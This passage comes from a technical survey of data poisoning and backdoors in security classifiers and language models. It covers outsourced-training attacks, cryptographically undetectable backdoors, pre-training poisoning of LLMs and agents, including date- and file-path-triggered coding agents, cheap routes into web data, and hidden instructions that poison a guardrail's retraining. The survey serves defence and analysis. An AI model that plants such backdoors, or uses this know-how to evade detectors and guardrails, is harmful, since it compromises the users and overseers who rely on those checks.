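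This rule also blocks legitimate input. When the researchers applied the complete defence to the two fields from the first experiment, it stopped every attack at poisoning rates up to 10%, but it blocked 12 of the 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment. In a separate test on the same comment field, the 90% rule rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few other comments contained commas or exclamation marks. On simple fields such as page numbers, the learned rules caused no false alarms.

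Lowering the requirement from 90% to 10% removed all the false alarms in a test with 43 legitimate usernames, and the rule still blocked all 13 attacks. That test involved no poisoning. In a different experiment, a simulated attacker who spread requests over 60 addresses got a chosen character into as many as half the values, which was too few for the 90% rule but would have been more than enough for a 10% rule. The lower setting therefore makes the firewall usable on ordinary text but also easier to poison. *WAPP* recommends that an operator approve extra characters one field at a time, after testing each new rule on representative legitimate requests.

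### How quickly should a detector learn?

Updating less often gives the operator more time to inspect the data, and a short burst of poison makes up a smaller share of three months' traffic than of one week's. In the upload example, an attacker limited to 10% per update would need two years instead of eight weeks if the operator updated the baseline every three months. But the detector might then not be trained on a new kind of attack for three months. The delay would matter most for new threats, such as the unfamiliar malware families on which Joyce and colleagues' detector did worse.

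Slower updates also help less than the two-year figure suggests, because legitimate change accumulates between updates and the limit on each update has to be looser. If legitimate uploads grow by 2% a week, a weekly limit can be as low as 2%, but an update every thirteen weeks must allow about 29%. An attacker who stays within the limit can therefore raise the baseline by about 29% in thirteen weeks on either schedule. The slower schedule helps only if someone uses the extra time to check where the growth comes from.

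Some builders retrain their classifier when the data appear to have changed, instead of on a fixed schedule. They use a drift detector, a separate learned tool that flags when new files differ from those the classifier was trained on. This avoids unnecessary retraining but gives an attacker another component to target. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines whether attacks designed for malware classifiers also work on drift detectors.

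An operator could also have the detector learn quickly from confirmed attacks and slowly from traffic that merely looks normal. This would suit an anomaly detector such as the upload monitor, where the poison has to pass as normal traffic. It would not have protected SpamBayes, which the attacker poisoned with messages correctly labelled as spam. If a filter like that learns quickly from attacks, it can block legitimate mail, and if it learns slowly, it leaves users exposed to new spam. Barreno and colleagues expect a similar trade-off in general, because changes that protect a learning method against the worst attacks usually make it less effective on average. How much average performance to give up depends on which error does more harm. A mail provider may let some new spam through for a few days, whereas a bank may accept more false alarms to stop a new attack sooner.

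## When someone else trains the model

The attackers in the preceding sections could influence some of the training data, but the builder still ran the training. In outsourced training, another party runs it and returns the finished model. A dishonest trainer is much more powerful than a poisoner, who submits a contribution *P* and has to predict which θ (the settings that training determines) the builder's training run will produce. The trainer can choose θ directly, as long as the model passes the buyer's acceptance test.

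*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined this threat for neural networks, which could take weeks to train on many processors. In one scenario, a user specifies the network's layers, hands the training to someone else and receives the weights, the numbers that determine its output. The user accepts the network if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a target, which might come from a contract or from a simpler model the user trained in-house. The trainer never sees the held-out data but may add training examples, change labels, adjust the learning settings or set weights by hand. In the other scenario, the user downloads a finished network and retrains part of it for a new task.

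### The stop-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues played the dishonest trainer with a network that finds and classifies traffic signs in photographs. It learned from 8,612 American images to distinguish stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To plant a backdoor, they added copies of training images with a small picture, about the size of a sticky note, on the sign. They labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. They tried three pictures as triggers:

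| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A user who looked only at average accuracy would probably have accepted all three backdoored networks. But in the network triggered by a bomb image, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might have noticed. The researchers also put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

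The user had fixed the network's layers, so the trainer could not attach a separate trigger detector. Instead, the existing weights were trained to detect the trigger, and Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active only when it was present.

Some of the backdoor's effect survived when the researchers retrained the network's last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The attacker in this test aimed to cause any error rather than a particular one. An honestly trained network correctly classified 70.2% of Swedish signs with the trigger, compared with 61.6% for the backdoored network. When the researchers strengthened the neurons that responded to the trigger before retraining, the backdoored network's accuracy on these signs fell to 45.1%. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was then 68.3%, about four points below the honestly trained network's.

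### Who outsources the training of security classifiers

Severi and colleagues observe that security companies mostly train their models in-house, which is a serious objection to applying this scenario to malware detectors. Many of these detectors, like EMBER's, also take little compute to train, so their builders have little reason to outsource the work.

Outsourcing is more plausible for organisations that need a classifier but lack the machines or the expertise. Gu and colleagues name services from Google and Microsoft that train models for customers in the cloud. Detectors built around a language model, such as the intrusion detector that Apurba and colleagues tested, usually depend on outside training too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that only a few laboratories train the large models these systems rely on.

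Anyone who buys a finished security product has, in effect, outsourced its training to the vendor. Even if the vendor is honest, an employee or intruder who could alter the training run would have the same power over every customer as a dishonest trainer would.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

A backdoor like the one in the traffic-sign network may leave traces that a better test would find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a trainer could plant a backdoor that no practical test would find. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The trainer keeps a secret way to turn any rejection into an approval, for instance by changing the last digits of the requested amount, and sells this service to applicants. The trainer of a malware detector could offer malware authors a similar way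 to evade detection.

They describe the situation with three algorithms:

- Train takes labelled examples and returns an honest classifier *h*, whose verdicts are +1 and −1.
- Backdoor takes examples from the same source and returns a classifier *h̃* together with a secret key *k*.
- Activate takes an input *x* and the key, and returns a slightly different input *x′* that gets the opposite verdict.

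In symbols, ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ γ and *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*), where γ is the largest change allowed.

Now suppose a test *A* receives one of the two classifiers and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the following difference is negligible:

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]|

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security, as key length does in encryption. The difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> and every higher power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. An efficient test would therefore flag backdoored classifiers hardly more often than honest ones.

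The definition depends on what the tester may examine. With query access, the tester can only submit inputs and observe the verdicts, which is all the access most customers of a security product have. With full access, the tester can also read the classifier's structure and every weight.

An undetectable backdoor evades every efficient test with the given kind of access. This is a much stronger claim than the one in the opening section, which relied on the weakness of one test, average error on a held-out sample.

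### A backdoor that opens with a signature

Suppose the trainer gives the classifier a hidden check for a secret pattern that an ordinary input matches with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. At *n* = 40, that is about one input in a trillion, so a buyer who tests millions of files will almost certainly not trigger it. But anyone who can read the classifier's code can also read the pattern and use it.

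Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature to build a backdoor that, in practice, only the attacker can use. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot practically forge one. The backdoored classifier contains only the public key. It treats one part of every input as a message and another part as the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the verdict specified in the message. Otherwise, it gives the same verdict as the classifier without the backdoor.

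A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. This is infeasible even with the complete code. Seeing many activated inputs does not help either, because each signature is valid for only one message. A vendor that captured malware with such a signature could block that file but could not derive a general trigger from it.

The construction works with any classifier. Its security requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same unproved assumption. However, a buyer with full access to the classifier might see the signature check and realize there is a backdoor, even if they couldn't use it.

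### Changing only the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from full access, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a method called random Fourier features. It produces a network with one hidden layer, whose verdict is the sign of a weighted sum:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* cos(2π(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>i</sub>*)) )

The trainer draws the vectors *g<sub>i</sub>* and the numbers *b<sub>i</sub>* at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights *w<sub>i</sub>*.

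An honest trainer draws each *g<sub>i</sub>* from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A dishonest one first picks a secret key *k*, then draws each *g<sub>i</sub>* so that *g<sub>i</sub>* · *k* is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by some number of full turns plus a half turn. Full turns change nothing, and a half turn reverses the sign of a cosine (the cosine of 60° is 0.5, and that of 240° is −0.5). Therefore:

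cos(2π(*g<sub>i</sub>* · (*x* + *k*) + *b<sub>i</sub>*)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>i</sub>*))

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the verdict flips regardless of the weights training produced, unless the sum was extremely close to zero. The dishonest trainer otherwise follows the agreed procedure exactly and uses the agreed data.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish the tampered vectors from untampered ones, even with all the weights and the training data. They assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem being hard. A similar construction works for another type of network with one hidden layer.

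This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. Activate adds *k* to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract the first from the second to get the key.

### Whether further training removes the backdoor

A buyer might try to remove a possible backdoor by training the model a little more on trusted data. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it would affect the model's errors. On ordinary inputs, the network's signature check always fails, and in most natural designs a small change to the weights that perform the check doesn't affect the errors. Further training therefore leaves the backdoor intact while the rest of the network learns as usual.

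Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can make an entire neural network immune to further training. The trainer combines three copies of the network and adds a final layer that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight can alter at most one copy's answer, and the other two still form a majority. Since no weight affects the output on its own, the training algorithm leaves them all unchanged. The new network gives the same outputs as the original and is about three times as large. However, a buyer who tried to retrain it would see no change, which should arouse suspicion.

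They leave open whether the backdoors that withstand full access can also be made to survive further training.

### Why this blocks robustness certificates

An adversarial example is an input that a small change has pushed to the wrong verdict, and a perfectly robust classifier has none. Suppose Train always returned perfectly robust classifiers, and an efficient program could certify a classifier's robustness by examining it. Suppose also that a trainer had an undetectable backdoor for Train. Every input to the backdoored classifier would then have an adversarial example nearby.

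If a backdoor is undetectable, no program can certify honest classifiers while rejecting backdoored ones, because that program would detect the backdoor. Any certification program must therefore either certify backdoored classifiers almost as often as honest ones or refuse to certify the honest ones too.

The signature construction completes the argument for programs that only query the classifier, because it works with any training method, including robust ones. The argument is weaker for programs that read the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Christ and Gunn with the observation, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the random-features network than the key provides. This attack must work about equally well on honest networks, since otherwise it would reveal which networks had the backdoor. The honest networks were therefore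 not robust to changes of this size. Completing the argument for full access would require combining a robust training method with a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who can read the weights, and the random-features construction does not provide that combination.

Instead of certifying the classifier, a buyer can modify it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages the classifier's scores over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. This cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and a trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will use can prepare a backdoor that relies on larger changes.

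### Deep networks and statistical undetectability

Bogdanov and colleagues went beyond a single hidden layer and proved a result for a class of deep networks. It has three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, which training never changes. This compresses *n* input values into a much smaller number, *m*.
2. The remaining layers, taken together as a function *g*, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much: α‖*u* − *v*‖ ≤ ‖*g*(*u*) − *g*(*v*)‖ ≤ β‖*u* − *v*‖ for all *u* and *v*. The ratio β/α is called the distortion.
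3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Every efficient training method that meets these constraints has a backdoored counterpart, which returns a network and a secret vector *z*. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem guarantees two things:

- No test can distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones with an advantage above √(*m*/*n*), however much computing power it has. This is why the backdoor is called statistically undetectable.
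- For any input *x*, the network's outputs for *x* and *x* + *z* are extremely close. An efficient attacker without *z* cannot find any two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The gap between what the two can achieve is at least a factor of 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup> / (√(*nm*) × distortion), if the usual assumptions about lattice problems hold.

If the first layer compresses 10,000 values into 100, the advantage is about 0.1 and the factor is about 10<sup>27</sup> divided by the distortion. Simply adding up the squares of the numbers in the matrix achieves roughly this advantage, because the total is slightly lower than expected when the matrix has been tampered with. The backdoor therefore becomes harder to detect as the compression increases, but the advantage does not become negligible in the sense that Goldwasser and colleagues require.

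The trainer plants the backdoor by choosing *z* first and then drawing the matrix *M* so that *Mz* is almost zero. Since *M*(*x* + *z*) = *Mx* + *Mz*, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for *x* + *z* as for *x* and cannot distinguish the two inputs.

This backdoor gives very different inputs nearly the same score, whereas the 2022 backdoors make a model classify similar inputs differently. With a malware detector, someone who knew *z* could start from a harmless file's feature vector and compute a very different vector with nearly the same score. But that vector need not belong to any working program, let alone the malware that the attacker wants to get past the detector. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that such pairs could produce false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems, but they do not demonstrate this on a classifier. They also suggest a benign use, in which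 a trainer reveals *z* to prove who trained a model.

Their demonstration uses a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, with similar pictures close together. They did not use a classifier, because reducing the list to ten classes would probably break the second constraint. A malware detector, which normally outputs a single score, would have the same problem. The network compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, for which √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little secrecy at that size. The researchers leave a precise estimate to future work.

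They also tested single layers with 100 inputs. The planted vector brought outputs more than a hundred million times closer together than any of three search methods could. The statistical guarantee no longer applies to a backdoor that strong, though they think it may still be infeasible to detect in practice.

### A sparse secret in an image classifier

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in standard image classifiers that had already been trained. Their method, Sparse Backdoor, adds random noise to some of the weights in the final layers, along with a component in a secret direction that involves only a few of each layer's inputs. A faint trigger spread over the image produces a signal in that direction, which the layers pass on until the classifier chooses the attacker's class.

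To detect the change, a test would have to determine whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in an unknown direction with few non-zero coordinates. This problem is called sparse PCA, after the method the traffic monitor in the last section used. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve it when the stretch is weak enough.

The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a reference copy that contains the noise but not the secret direction. Choudhary and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this copy gives the same verdicts as the original on almost all inputs, and they conclude that any sound detector must treat it as clean. However, the proof does not show that the noise is undetectable. Honest publishers do not normally add such noise to their models, so a buyer might treat it as a warning sign.

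The researchers tested three kinds of network on three image collections. The average attack success rate ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 0.2 and 9.1 percentage points. The noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so at these sizes an accuracy test could often distinguish a backdoored network from its reference copy. On pictures of house numbers, for example, one type of network averaged 94.3% accuracy with the noise alone and 85.2% with the backdoor. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow wider, and some of these networks were evidently too small for it to predict their behavior well. A buyer who did not know what accuracy to expect might still miss the difference, and three existing backdoor scanners did little better than guessing.

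The researchers retrained the final layers on a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set, with uneven results. On the house numbers, this cut the attack success rate for one type of network from 80.4% to 3.1%. On a collection of ordinary photographs, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time against two of the three types after 20 passes through the data. The accuracy of one of these two rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after a single pass, close to its original 80.2%, so a buyer could easily have concluded that the retraining had repaired it.

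### What is proved and what is inferred

| Construction | What a tester may examine | What the attacker can do | Where the proof applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Verdicts only | Choose the verdict on an altered input | Any classifier |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Weights and training data | Flip the verdict on an altered input | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
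| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Weights, with unlimited computing | Make two distant inputs produce nearly the same output | Deep networks that meet three constraints |
| Sparse Backdoor (Choudhary and colleagues) | Weights | Send images with the trigger to a chosen class | Image classifiers, compared with a noisy reference copy |

All these proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and they apply only to particular types of model and tester. None of the three papers tests a malware detector, spam filter or intrusion detector, so any conclusion about those systems is an inference.

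The signature result applies most directly to security classifiers, because it covers any classifier and many customers can only submit files and read the verdicts. The full-access results do not cover the boosted decision trees that EMBER and many other malware detectors use. A buyer who ordered a hundred decision trees could rule out an added signature check by confirming that the delivered model contained a hundred trees and nothing else.

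Program files pose another difficulty. In the theory, Activate can change any of the input's values, but the clean-label experiments showed that an attacker can freely set only a few of EMBER's features in a real program. A dishonest trainer might get around this by making the backdoor depend only on values that malware authors can control. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on discrete or structured inputs, which include program files.

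Backdoor scanners can still be useful despite the proofs, because they may catch an attacker who uses a cruder method. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable. But a buyer cannot infer from a clean scan that the model has no backdoor, because a skilled enough trainer might have planted one that the scanner cannot find.

### Proofs of correct training

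If inspecting the finished model is not enough, the buyer can ask for evidence of how the trainer produced it. In verifiable training, the trainer returns the model with a mathematical proof that the model came from running an agreed algorithm on agreed data. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the training, and a trainer who cheated would almost certainly fail the check.

The proof also has to cover the random numbers, since the random-features backdoor requires tampering only with them. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this. The buyer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly. In a simple joint scheme, each server commits to a secret number before seeing the others', then all the servers reveal their numbers and combine them. As long as one server chooses honestly and all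 of them reveal their numbers, the others cannot bias the result.

Together, these measures would stop all the backdoors in this section if the buyer specifies the algorithm and the data. The trainer in Gu and colleagues' attack would have to account for the added images. The signature check and the sparse secret would not match what the agreed algorithm produces. Honestly generated random numbers would prevent both the random-features backdoor and the one in the compressing first layer.

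The main burden falls on the trainer, who has to do considerably more work than honest training alone would take. Goldwasser and colleagues hope the technology will mature enough to be practical. For a small detector, the buyer could instead supply the random seed, repeat the training and compare the results, but a buyer who can do that has little need to outsource the training.

The problem is harder when the buyer pays for expertise as well as computing power. If the trainer chooses the algorithm, the buyer has no agreed procedure to check the work against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case open. Most customers of security companies are in this position, since they don't specify how the vendor should build its detector or which files to train it on.

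A proof of correct training also does not protect against clean-label poisoning or label spoofing. A vendor that trained on a poisoned threat feed could prove that it carried out every step correctly and still deliver a backdoored detector.

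## When the model or its software is downloaded

A security team that downloads a public language model gets a network that strangers trained for other purposes, whereas a buyer who outsources training at least chooses the trainer and sets the task. Teams now adapt such models to triage alerts (decide which ones an analyst should examine), recognise phishing emails or catch prompt injection (instructions to a language model hidden in the text it reads).

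Developers first pre-train a language model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. They then train it on selected examples until it follows instructions, and some publish the weights. Anyone can fine-tune published weights, which means training them a little further on a small specialised dataset, and publish the result under a new name. The security team downloads one of these versions, along with its settings and the libraries that run it, and may fine-tune it again on the team's own alerts.

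Tampering with this chain can produce learned misbehaviour or plant ordinary malicious code, and a check for one usually misses the other. Learned misbehaviour is stored in the model's weights. These are only numbers, so a malware scanner finds no malicious code in them, and detecting the misbehaviour requires testing how the model behaves. Malicious code hidden in the model file or a library runs with the user's permissions, and it can steal passwords even when every verdict the model gives is correct.

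| What the team inherits | What an attacker could do | Checks that may catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Publish pages that teach a hidden rule | Filtering the text; testing the model's behaviour |
| Fine-tuning examples | Add misleading examples | Checking labels and sources; testing behaviour |
| Published weights | Train or edit in a backdoor | Testing behaviour; inspecting the weights |
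| Model file and the code shipped with it | Include a program that runs on loading | Malware scans; file formats that hold only numbers |
| Prompt templates and settings | Change what enters or leaves the model | Reading the files; comparing them with the originals |
| Libraries | Steal data or interfere with training | Code review; monitoring what the software does |

### An alert-triage model that ignored one user

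In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) imagine a team that protects critical infrastructure and runs a language model on its own computers to sort alerts. About nine in ten alerts need no further work. When a stranger publishes a fine-tuned version of the same model with a better benchmark score, the team switches to it. The new version dismisses every alert about a user called Alice.

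To test this, they wrote 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious, each with a user's name. They added 100 malicious alerts from Alice, all labelled benign, and fine-tuned two public models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 4 billion, on all 1,100 alerts. They kept another 100 of Alice's malicious alerts for testing.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
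|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, clean fine-tuning | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1, poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3, clean fine-tuning | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3, poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that poisoning created a perfect backdoor in models that still looked about 4.5 times as accurate as the originals, but the models may simply have learned to label every alert benign. Since 85% of the alerts were benign, a program that did this would score about 85% and would also dismiss everything from Alice.

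The scores fit this explanation closely. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 never called one of Alice's alerts benign, as we would expect from a model that always answers "malicious". Such a model's accuracy equals the share of malicious alerts in the test. If that share was 17.3%, a model that always answered "benign" would score 82.7%, as both poisoned models did. The two models were ten points apart after clean fine-tuning, so they would be unlikely to reach the same score in some other way. However, the make-up of the test set is uncertain, because the stated split leaves 100 ordinary alerts for testing, and a single run on 100 alerts cannot score 82.7%.

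The results don't include how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught. If they caught most of them, the poisoning had created a real backdoor. If they caught none, the training had broken the models, which any team would notice after trying a few malicious alerts. Even a real backdoor would explain only part of Qwen3's failure, because the cleanly trained version already dismissed 71% of Alice's alerts.

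The experiment does show that accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a triage model. A model that always answered "benign" would be right on about 90% of the imagined team's alerts. The team should at least ask what share of malicious alerts a model catches, although that figure would not reveal a backdoor limited to a single user.

### Backdoors in coding agents

Models that write code provide better examples of narrow backdoors. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that one of the security company's researchers trained to repair vulnerabilities. The researcher also trained them to add one extra line, harmless in this case, when they repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. On ordinary projects, they were to make only the repair. The models recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style, rather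 than from a secret word that a defender could search for. To keep the backdoor narrow, the researcher used other kernels as counterexamples in training.

*SilentCall* (2026) uses the date as a trigger. Its training set came from about 9,000 artificial conversations in which an assistant runs commands for a programmer. Each conversation had a benign version, set before 2026, and a poisoned version, set in 2026, in which the assistant also sent data to an outside store. A team that tested such a model before 2026 would see only normal behaviour, however many inputs it tried.

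In Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. An attacker may not need to train anything. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a hidden malicious behaviour, though agents built on the most advanced models could spot the unusual edits. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, reported that Microsoft had not yet seen this technique in real attacks.

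A backdoored model can reach security teams the same way it reaches other users, because they download weights and datasets from the same public sites. The possible harm depends on what the tool is allowed to do. If software accepts only "benign" or "malicious" from a model, a backdoor can cause a wrong verdict but cannot run a command. A triage agent that can search logs, close alerts or disconnect computers has powers much closer to a coding agent's. Its backdoor may also be easier to trigger, because alerts routinely contain file names and commands that the intruder chose, whereas an attacker targeting a coding agent has to get the trigger into a programmer's files or requests.

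### How many documents it takes to poison pre-training

An attacker who cannot get a team to download a particular model might try to poison the text that many models learn from. Researchers used to measure such an attack by its share of the training data, which made it look impractical for large models. An attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to poison 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens.

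In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

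Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

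The weight calculation for clean-label backdoors suggests that this happens because text without the trigger does little to weaken the planted rule. Such text may still weaken it somewhat, because a large network reuses the same weights for many purposes. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

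They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a security team does. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and changing the amount of clean data had little effect on the backdoor. A team therefore can't assume that mixing a suspect dataset with plenty of its own alerts will make the dataset safe.

However, the figure of 250 comes from an easy task. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. The main experiments also stopped before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

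Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when it met the trigger, which was either a rare string of symbols or any file path containing a certain company's name.

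The backdoor survived the clean training, and it grew stronger with model size. With the company's name as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest. The largest model's rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was the rare string. These rates favor the attacker, because Hu and colleagues tried each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent obeyed the rule at least once. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked better than imitation conversations that demonstrated it, so filtering out conspicuous examples is less likely to stop the attack. Tests of general ability did not reveal the backdoor.

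With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run, compared with 20% at the full poisoning rate. A tenth as many documents had been enough to plant the gibberish rule, although those documents were longer, so the total amount of text was similar. The finding that so few documents are enough therefore does not carry over to this harder behaviour. A rule such as "dismiss alerts that mention this program" might be easier to plant than a complete command, but these experiments did not test such a rule.

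### Whether the routes into web data are closed

Attackers also need a way to get their documents into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two. One uses large image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain's registration lapses, someone else can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

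The other route used Wikipedia, which regularly publishes complete copies of itself. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before a copy is made stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits, cautiously estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. Their estimate ignores limits on how fast one person can edit.

The first of these routes is partly closed. Six of the ten datasets they examined now include a hash for each image, and a popular download tool can reject pictures that don't match. This check discards a lot of data because websites often resize or recompress pictures. In one dataset, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so enforcing the check would discard more than 60% of them. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random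 order, or holding each copy back for a day so that editors could correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem, but that does not show that they fixed it.

Attackers can also poison training data through comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a comment is to end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove low-quality pages. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting could manage. Advertisements did not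 work because their text never reached the training data.

The estimate is based on one publicly documented set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the rewriting removed gibberish like that used in the 2025 experiments but preserved about two thirds of false claims written in normal prose.

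They also trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the comments raised the preference for that company by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7 points remained in the smallest and fewer than 3 in the largest. Larger models thus retained less of the effect, whereas they retained more in the experiments with computer agents. Fine-tuning may alter a preference between companies more easily because it is not tied to a trigger, but the studies also used different models and training methods. Neither trend can safely be extended to the largest models.

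An attacker targeting one security team would probably do better to publish an attractive fine-tuned model than to poison web data. Publishing a model is quicker and gives the attacker full control over its training. To poison web data, the attacker would have to act long before the team picked a model, without knowing which one it would pick.

### Guardrails that learn from attacks

A guardrail is a classifier that screens what people ask a language model, or what the model answers. Many guardrails are adapted language models. Guardrails need updating as new jailbreaks appear, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In a method called Rapid Response, the builder collects jailbreaks that got through, has a second language model write variations on them, and trains the guardrail on the results.

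Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker can hide instructions to the second model inside a jailbreak, so that model writes the attacker's training examples instead. The attacker can't choose the labels for those examples, because all the output of this process counts as unsafe. The senders of dictionary messages to SpamBayes couldn't choose their labels either.

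The main test used Llama Guard 4, a guardrail that Meta publishes. The researchers poisoned 1% of its 6,000 new training examples, which took 18 submitted jailbreaks. Depending on the examples they planted, the guardrail then blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law, or every harmless question written in a particular format. They could also make it miss up to 96% of harmful requests that included a particular harmless topic. The planted examples left that topic out, which taught the guardrail to treat it as a sign of safety. A much smaller guardrail, Prompt Guard 2, learned a backdoor of this kind when the researchers added the examples directly to its training data.

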